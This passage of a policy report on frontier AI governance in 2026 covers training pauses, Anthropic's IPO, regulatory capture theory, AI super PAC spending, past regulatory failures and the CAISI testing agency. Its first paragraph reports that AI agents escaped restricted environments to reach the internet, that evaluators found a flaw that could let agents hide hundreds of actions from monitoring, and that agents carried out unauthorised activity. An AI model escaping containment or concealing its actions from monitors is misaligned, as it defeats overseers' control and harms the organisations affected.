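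It is still uncertain how much the pauses fixed. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before training resumed. On 22 October the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

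### Share offerings and the call to slow down

The money at stake has grown quickly. Moran reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, raised $75 billion in June, which rose to $85.7 billion when its underwriters bought extra shares. Anthropic will pass that total only if its own underwriters use their option to buy more.

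Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can afford this because it had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the offering. The later payments are a bigger problem because they only make sense if revenue keeps growing fast, and a long delay to a new model would put that growth at risk.

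Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to hurry. Its seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Pressure is more likely to come through the share price, which affects employees' wealth and the cost of raising more money. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that analysts might see Anthropic as slow and too safe if OpenAI released a better chatbot first. David Hsu of the Wharton School said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that its abilities could outpace safety.

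In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September, Amodei urged the global AI industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to work on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended). In an essay that January, quoted in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he had called legislation "the only solution" to the pressure of the commercial race.

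A company in the two-company game should want this, since both companies do better if both test. It could also benefit Anthropic in particular, because a general slowdown tends to preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. That possible benefit is a reason to have someone other than the leading companies decide how long a slowdown lasts and what developers must do with the time, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

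An agreement to slow down would also need enforcement, because each company could still gain by breaking it. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September is voluntary and carries no legal penalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic's prospectus makes clear the company won't slow down alone. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research.

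On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further than the prospectus, promising that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Taken literally, this could require Anthropic to pause alone, a commitment it had dropped in February. The statement includes no threshold for a pause and names no outsider to decide when the company is confident enough, so it would be difficult to show that Anthropic had broken its promise.

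## Regulatory capture and political money

A company that finds a safety rule expensive can try to change it. AI developers and their investors lobby legislators, advise officials and fund election campaigns. Much of this is ordinary politics, and officials need some of the information that companies provide. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. People on both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of capture, usually without explaining what would prove it.

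### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The idea of regulatory capture is usually traced to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article. Stigler wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...", rejecting the view that governments regulate only to correct market failures.

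He explained it as a kind of trade. A government can give companies things they can't get by themselves, such as limits on new competitors, and companies can give politicians money and votes. The public mostly stays out of it because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and gives the money to ten companies. Each company gains $10 million, which pays for a lot of lobbyists, while each consumer has little reason to fight the rule over $1. Frontier safety rules have the same imbalance, since a few developers bear the costs and the benefits are spread over everybody.

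Stigler's theory explains why capture happens, but it isn't much help in deciding whether it has happened in a particular case. An essay in ProMarket says his most famous line "overclaims". If industries acquire nearly all regulation, any rule an industry can tolerate looks like proof of capture.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed something stricter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book Carpenter and Moss (2013) edited. Their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to do three things:

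- state the public interest that the regulation was meant to serve
- show that the regulation moved away from it
- show that the industry's actions caused the move.

The first step is hard because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one could look for it in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well when an agency neglects a statutory duty, but it works badly for frontier AI, because Congress hasn't passed a safety statute and the usual complaint is that companies influence the laws themselves.

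### Weak rules, high barriers and ordinary lobbying

Through regulatory capture, an industry can get rules weakened, which Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture, or large companies can get rules added that keep smaller rivals out.

Suppose a state wants developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that tells legislators this is too short and explains why is lobbying, and the legislators may learn something from it. If nobody on the state's staff can judge whether the explanation is true, the state depends on industry expertise. This makes capture easier, but an honest developer might still give good advice. If the developer knows it can meet the deadline but gets it extended to 15 days, it has weakened the rule for its own benefit. If it asks for a one-hour deadline because it has overnight staff and its smaller rivals don't, it is using the rule as a barrier to competition.

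Rules can also favor large companies without anyone planning it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, the economist who studied drug approvals. Established companies can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small ones can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. In both cases the rules may still have done more good than harm. A barrier to entry is therefore a drawback of a safety rule, but it doesn't show who wanted the rule or why.

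### What policy experts have seen

Most attempts to influence AI policy happen in private, so for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who watch the process. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and think-tank staff but also with a current and a former congressional staffer. They didn't approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel of influence as important.

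| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by presenting regulation as a threat to the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and supplying the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models and publicising favourable examples |
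| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Reaching officials through press coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write standards |

These counts show what the experts noticed, not how much each channel changed policy. The interviewers first showed every expert a list of channels, which probably led them to mention some they would otherwise have left out. The low count for donations is out of date because the interviews took place before AI investors and companies put more than $100 million into the 2026 elections.

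Most of the experts didn't think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence in stronger terms, as a growing threat to the rule of law. The two years between the papers may explain some of the difference.

The experts mostly feared weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one said that barriers to entry don't matter much when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another argued that AI developers weren't trying to build such barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful. That reason no longer holds, given how much Anthropic now earns.

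*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines a less obvious kind of agenda-setting, which works through safety research itself. Companies describe their tests of dangerous abilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks, but describe the science of testing as too young for detailed laws. Anthropic, for instance, wrote to California in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Both descriptions support funding more research and leaving the companies in charge for now.

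Yew and Judge's argument is about the effect on regulation, and they don't claim that the tests are useless or the companies insincere. The record on that effect is mixed. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final act included a limited exemption. But the voluntary frameworks didn't prevent legislation in the US, where California, New York and Illinois copied them and made them compulsory. The companies did influence the content of these laws, since each state requires developers to follow a plan that they write themselves.

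Official consultations are easier to study than private meetings because agencies publish the comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI to test whether companies flood regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. About half of all self-citations came from just 38 organisations, which included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capture.

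The word "alone" matters here because a company with good access to officials has less need to write a well-referenced comment, and its most valuable information is probably unpublished. The study also couldn't measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the consultations never led to a rule. Agencies often reject even the comments they discuss. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

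### New York's amendments

New York's RAISE Act is a good case for the Carpenter–Moss test because the legislature passed one version in June 2025, and Governor Hochul agreed to sign only after the legislature promised to pass a different version.

The June version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a prohibition the amended act does not contain. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The June version also defined large developers by their spending on computing power for training, with a threshold of $100 million. The amended act defines them by revenue, so it leaves out well-funded start-ups that the June version could have covered.

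Applying the test first requires a statement of the public interest. The June bill could serve as one, since both houses voted for it, but it never took effect, and the governor is also elected. She could argue that a clear law matching California's served the public better than a stricter law that companies couldn't interpret. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague phrase for a company deciding whether to launch a product.

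Removing the prohibition and cutting the fines moved the act away from what the legislature had chosen. But the amendments also created a new state office that can write further rules, and New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports rather than adopting California's 15 days.

The case for capture lacks evidence for its third part. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the bill, and in November 2025 Leading the Future, a campaign group funded by AI investors, named the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as a target. The industry got much of what it wanted, but Hochul had other reasons to compromise. California had just passed a milder law that New York could match, and Trump's order of 11 December had put states with strict AI laws at risk of lawsuits and of losing broadband money. Any of these could have been enough to make her compromise.

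To count as capture, the shift must also be repeated. The suspicion is a bit stronger here, because a ban on unreasonably risky releases has now twice failed to get past a governor. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained such a ban, after heavy industry opposition. Two cases in two years could be a pattern, or the two governors could have had the same honest doubts about the same vague standard.

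The amendments weakened the legislation in ways the industry wanted, and its lobbying probably contributed. Calling them regulatory capture would require better evidence of what caused them, such as drafts showing that the governor's office adopted a company's wording against the advice of the governor's own staff.

### Anthropic's support for regulation

Anthropic faces the opposite accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

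Anthropic tries to influence policy. It endorsed SB 53 before California passed it, and it has opposed federal attempts to override state laws. It also has a commercial interest in some kinds of regulation. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. This description fits Anthropic well, because it had published a safety framework two years before SB 53 required one.

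But a company can profit from a law that is good for the public. Under the Carpenter–Moss test, Sacks would have to show that Anthropic moved regulation away from the public interest, and SB 53 is poor evidence of that. Its revenue threshold exempts the start-ups Sacks was worried about from needing a safety framework. A company trying to keep small competitors out would have wanted a lower threshold or a licensing requirement.

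Anthropic's record on SB 1047 doesn't fit Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture either. The company asked California to make the bill less prescriptive, and gave it only qualified support after amendments. If this was part of a capture strategy, the strategy was to weaken rules, which isn't what Sacks alleged. Critics who want stricter rules could reasonably ask whether the public lost something when Anthropic helped soften the bill.

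Accusations of capture can be a form of lobbying. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose complaints about capture serve their own interests, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the government. That doesn't make him wrong, but anyone who claims that a rival's favoured law is corrupt needs the same proof.

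The verdict on Anthropic could change, because the company has since become one of the largest corporate spenders on AI politics and might have enough influence to shape the details of a federal law. If Congress required every developer to buy an expensive certificate of a kind that Anthropic already held, and dropped the exemption for small companies at Anthropic's request, the case would come much closer to meeting all three parts of the test.

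### Who paid for the 2026 campaign

Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation in the midterm elections. Both rely on super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of national rules. Public First wants stricter oversight. One of its founders, former congressman Brad Carson, told the Los Angeles Times that Public First had to get involved because of Leading the Future (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

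The table combines fundraising figures that Scripps News (2026) published before the election with spending figures and results that NDTV Profit (2026) published just after it.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
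| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

By these figures, the side that wanted more regulation spent at least as much as the side that wanted less, and it concentrated the money on far fewer candidates. This is unusual. In Stigler's account, the public has no organised defender because nobody has enough at stake to pay for one. Here part of the industry paid, which helps the cause of regulation but makes it depend on what Anthropic wants.

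Neither network was the biggest spender in the election. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight between the two networks was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

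Spending alone can't explain the result, because the network with almost twice as much money was on Bores's side. The result therefore doesn't show that AI money can end the career of anyone who regulates AI. The early attack ads weren't about AI regulation either. According to the Los Angeles Times, they criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that sells software to the immigration authorities, and he said that he had left because of that work. Some votes against him may therefore have reflected views on immigration rather than on safety frameworks.

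The attack may still have worked as a warning. A legislator in another state considering an AI bill will notice the $8 million, whatever was in the ads. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors tougher rules, said in February that politicians in both parties were scared of a repeat of 2024, when Fairshake helped defeat several critics of cryptocurrency. This kind of influence is hard to measure because its main effect would be to keep legislators from introducing bills.

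The victory cost Leading the Future further donations from two backers. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he wouldn't give more.

### November's losses and the problem of safe seats

Leading the Future's worst defeat in November was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Democrat Annie Andrews despite more than $4.1 million in support from the network. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the figure at $4.8 million and attributes the spending to a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado,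 who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help.

Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Two-thirds of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But Democrats won all over the country, including in places where neither network had spent anything. Graham might have lost even if AI had not been an issue, and some of Public First's candidates might have won without its money.

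Leading the Future could point to 41 wins out of 48, or 85 percent, compared with 59 percent for Public First. These percentages provide almost no evidence of influence. Miller and colleagues report that the candidates Leading the Future supported in the general election were largely in seats considered safe.

A political group's win rate doesn't show whether its money changed any results, because it also depends on how likely its candidates were to win anyway. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 percent chance should expect about 43 wins even if its money has no effect. A group that backs 17 candidates in even races should expect only 8 or 9, so if it wins 10, its money might have made a difference, despite its lower win rate. Fairshake's 85 percent win rate in 2024 has this problem. It won 52 of the 61 races in which it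 spent at least $100,000, but only 12 of those wins were in battlegrounds.

Money can matter more in a primary. Few people vote in primaries, and in a safe seat the winner will almost certainly go to Congress, so a few million dollars of advertising might decide who holds the seat. Measuring that effect would require comparing similar primaries with and without the money, rather than counting how many supported candidates won in November.

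Donors may also back likely winners because they want a hearing afterwards, which a donation can help them get even if it doesn't change the election result. Such access is most useful for stopping legislation, which takes fewer allies than passing it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that anyone serious about passing AI regulation would need a broad coalition.

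Even so, the network's support doesn't guarantee that a politician will agree with it. The network spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails". The first good evidence of what the money bought will come from comparing the new members' votes with those of similar members who received none.

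### What lobbying lenders did before 2008

Research on the financial industry has gone further, because lenders leave detailed records of their lobbying and their loans. In *A Fistful of Dollars* (2012), the economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel matched American lenders' lobbying disclosures with their mortgage lending from 2000 to 2007. The disclosures list the issues and bills involved, so the economists could separate lobbying on mortgages and securitisation (selling loans on to investors) from other lobbying.

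Lenders that lobbied more on these issues took more risks. They lent more relative to borrowers' incomes, sold on a faster-growing share of their loans, and expanded their lending faster. In 2008, more borrowers fell behind on their payments in areas where the lobbying lenders had grown faster, and those lenders' stocks did unusually badly during the main events of the crisis.

The economists found that lobbying on subjects unrelated to mortgages didn't have the same association with risky lending. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because aggressive companies both lobby a lot and lend recklessly. It doesn't rule out that lenders who already planned to make risky loans lobbied to protect them. In that case the plans would have led to the lobbying, though successful lobbying could still have let the risk grow.

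Igan and Mishra also studied how members of Congress voted on financial regulation in the years before the crisis. Legislators were more likely to switch to supporting deregulation when they had personal connections to the affected companies' lobbyists, and when those companies spent more on lobbying. This is much better evidence of influence than a win rate, because the study tracks how the same politicians voted in office over time.

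The mortgage study is a reason to pay attention when an AI developer lobbies hard against a particular safety duty, because that developer may have the most to hide or the most to change. The study can't show how large the effect would be in AI. Thousands of lenders made millions of comparable loans, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and some of them lobby for stricter rules. Researchers would also need an independent measure of each developer's risk-taking, but the incident reports that California began collecting in January 2026 still depend on what the companies choose to recognise as an incident.

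## Regulators with conflicting duties or too few staff

Lobbyists mostly try to change rules, but a regulator can become weaker even when its rules stay the same. It may have a second duty that conflicts with safety, too few staff to check what companies do, or leaders who make clear they want fewer confrontations with industry. Counting only the laws passed and repealed would not reveal these problems.

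### Promoting an industry while policing it

An agency has a dual mandate when it must both promote an industry and police its safety. The two duties are often compatible, because accidents are bad for business. They conflict when a precaution is expensive and the accident it prevents is unlikely in any given year, because the expense is much easier to see than an accident that was prevented.

Congress has split up or narrowed two well-known dual mandates. One belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both encourage civilian nuclear power and license the reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the commission's own experts, doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work and accused the commission of putting the industry's growth first. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and promotion to a separate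 agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

Congress removed the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) duty to promote air commerce in 1996, after a ValuJet plane crashed in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The transport secretary vouched for the airline's safety after the crash, although FAA staff had suggested months earlier that the agency consider recertifying it. The change to the FAA's duties was limited. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they wanted to address a public perception of conflict, not reorganise the FAA, and the law still requires its administrator to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics".

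### Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, had a stronger conflict because it earned money from the companies it inspected. From 1982 it leased seabed to oil companies and collected royalties on what they produced, but it also approved their drilling plans and inspected their rigs. More drilling brought the government more revenue, and safety rules could slow drilling.

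On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. In its January 2011 report, *Deep Water*, the national commission appointed by President Obama concluded that the offshore drilling regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had a financial incentive to promote drilling since its creation.

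Former directors of MMS told the commission that royalty issues had taken up most of their time, at the expense of safety. The agency's budget was at its lowest in 1996, just as companies were moving into deeper and more dangerous water. By 2010 MMS had about 55 inspectors for roughly 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Almost half of the inspectors who answered a government survey didn't think they had enough training.

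MMS also gave way on technical questions. Companies argued that blowout preventers, the stacks of valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, were reliable enough to need less testing, and MMS halved the required frequency of pressure tests. Later studies cast doubt on the equipment's reliability, but the agency didn't tighten the rule. In 1991 it proposed requiring every operator to keep a plan for managing safety risks. Industry and sceptical political appointees delayed the proposal for almost 20 years, and the plans still weren't compulsory when the well blew out.

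At Macondo, BP asked to place a cement plug unusually deep in the well, and MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The crew then misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well wasn't sealed. MMS had no rule requiring that test or explaining how to carry it out.

The commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean, so an agency without a revenue duty might not have prevented the blowout. The effects of the dual mandate and the small budget are also hard to separate. But the two probably made each other worse, because an agency that wants revenue from the next lease has little reason to spend scarce money on inspectors, and without experts it finds it hard to argue with a company that wants fewer tests.

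Within weeks of the blowout, the interior secretary announced that he would split leasing, safety and revenue collection among three bodies. The commission wanted to go further and give the safety agency a head with a fixed term, so that a new president couldn't simply replace them.

### Silicon Valley Bank and a change of tone

Supervisors can also become more hesitant without any change in their duties. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mostly served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023. Customers had withdrawn $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, the day before, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion that morning. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the Fed's own role that April.

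Barr described changes in both the rules and the way supervisors applied them. A 2018 law had raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed relaxed many standards for banks in between. SVB had about $211 billion in assets by the end of 2021. Barr's team estimated that under the old rules it would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. Making up that shortfall wouldn't have saved it from a run this large, but it might have forced managers to face the problem sooner.

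The change in supervisory culture is harder to document. Fed staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them, even though no formal policy required it. Supervisors did notice many of SVB's problems, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Staff started work on an enforcement agreement in August 2022 but hadn't completed it seven months later.

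Many people think bad management explains more of the failure than supervision does, and Barr listed the bank's board and managers first among the causes. They had bought long-term bonds that would lose value if interest rates rose, then removed protection against that risk, and the bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Randal Quarles, who led Fed supervision during the rollback, has disputed that his changes contributed. Most banks under the same rules survived, so management better explains why SVB failed and others didn't.

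But management doesn't explain why supervisors were so slow to act on problems they had already found. The evidence about tone comes largely from staff who had a reason to blame instructions from above, in a review led by an official who favored stricter rules. Still, it suggests that the change in culture slowed the Fed down. Outsiders could look for the same problem at another agency by measuring how long it takes to act on each finding.

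### What an inspection achieves

Staff shortages are easier to measure. Signature Bank failed two days after SVB, and its federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, found that about 40 percent of the positions on its New York teams for large banks had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. This doesn't show what more staff would have achieved. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because agencies tend to send inspectors to companies that have just had accidents. Inspected companies can therefore look more dangerous than others, or seem to have improved when they were only returning to normal after a bad year.

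David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. California's workplace safety agency had randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The economists matched each of 409 randomly inspected workplaces with one in the same industry that the agency could have chosen but didn't. The same rules applied to both groups, so the main difference was whether an inspector had come.

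Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell 9.4 percent relative to the uninspected ones, with a plausible range of about 2 to 18 percent. The cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The economists estimated that an inspection saved about $355,000 in injury claims and lost work over five years, and they found no sign that it reduced employment, sales or a company's chance of survival. They could have missed a small effect on jobs, but probably not a large one.

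In at least one field, therefore, inspections are worth paying for even without new rules. The result applies only partly to AI. California's inspectors could recognise a known hazard, such as a missing machine guard, and fine the employer for it. Testers of frontier models often have to devise the test first, and federal testers in the United States can't impose penalties.

### CAISI's mission and staff

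In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), a draft from the previous month kept "Safety" in the name and left the responsibilities largely unchanged. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

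Under the announcement, CAISI would keep much of the safety work. It would test for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models. It would also be industry's main contact in government and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

This is a dual mandate, though a milder one than MMS had, because CAISI doesn't collect royalties from developers. If CAISI published a finding of serious danger in an American model, European officials could use it to justify the rules that CAISI is supposed to oppose.

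President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy*. The center's second renaming hardly matters, because the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

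Leadership turnover has been a bigger problem. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. This may have been a fair concern, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, but he could have stepped aside from them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers partly attributed the move to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, who runs the parent institute, took over as acting director. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

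CAISI is also short of money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year government loan. The table compares CAISI's funding with two proposals and with the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute. The UK figure is an inference from Transformer's statement that the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and the AP's that CAISI has about an eighth of the institute's budget.

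| | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISI's regular funding, fiscal 2026 | $10 million |
| The same with half of the loan | $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee approved in June | $20 million a year |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | $100 million |
| UK institute, implied by the two comparisons | $80–90 million |

Representative Obernolte, who sponsored the first bill, thinks CAISI needs nearly $100 million a year. He withdrew an amendment to provide it, telling colleagues that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources instead attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

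Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same hearing that CAISI could use more resources, because the experts it needs can easily earn more at a private company. Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the AP, in the report La Nación published, that testers who look only at an agent's final answer can miss a huge mistake along the way. They have to examine every step, which takes more time.

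### More access, little influence

CAISI's access to models has nevertheless grown. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for CAISI testing to become mandatory for the most powerful models.

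By contrast, Trump's executive order that month states that its voluntary testing framework doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order gives the government up to 30 days with each model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

The order also put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the framework. They only had to consult CAISI's parent institute, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. This makes some sense for a framework about hacking, but it left the government's main testers of frontier models in a supporting role.

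The dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, suggests that more testing wouldn't have been enough. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the government restricted it, but Transformer reports that the evaluation had little influence on the decision. Senior officials and business leaders with access to the president argued over the decision among themselves. A larger staff might have produced a better evaluation, but officials could still have ignored it.

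Transformer reports that in June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and Congress began asking why in August. CAISI can evidently still publish general guidance and at least some findings about Chinese models, so the AP's November description of it as having stopped publishing its research is too broad. The website of its parent institute, NIST, lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June. NIST's news list also includes CAISI guidance on handling incidents in "super intelligence" training, a phrase that suggests the guidance was written after the September renaming. Whether CAISI can publish assessments of American models would be a better test of its independence.

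In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Mythos dispute somewhat supports this explanation, because the people who knew most about the model were far from the people making the decision. But the move could also make it harder for CAISI to publish findings that embarrass the president's advisers.

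Congress could protect CAISI by writing its duties into law, as the AI Security and Innovation Act would. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI elsewhere within the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Department of Energy is one candidate, but it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear power and has supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Moving CAISI would help only if the new department's mission conflicted less with safety.

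### Britain's renamed institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. People worried about discrimination had reason to object, but the institute continued its work on catastrophic risks, including research on how to keep AI systems under human control.

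The British institute also has a version of the dual mandate. It belongs to a government department that promotes technology, and the announcement of its new name referred to unleashing economic growth. Like CAISI, it has no direct regulatory powers.

The two bodies differ most clearly in staff and influence. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that the British institute found, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, so these documents are an imperfect measure. Still, the two bodies have similar new names and similarly weak powers but seem to have produced quite different results, so a new name is poor evidence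 that oversight has weakened.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the aviation argument

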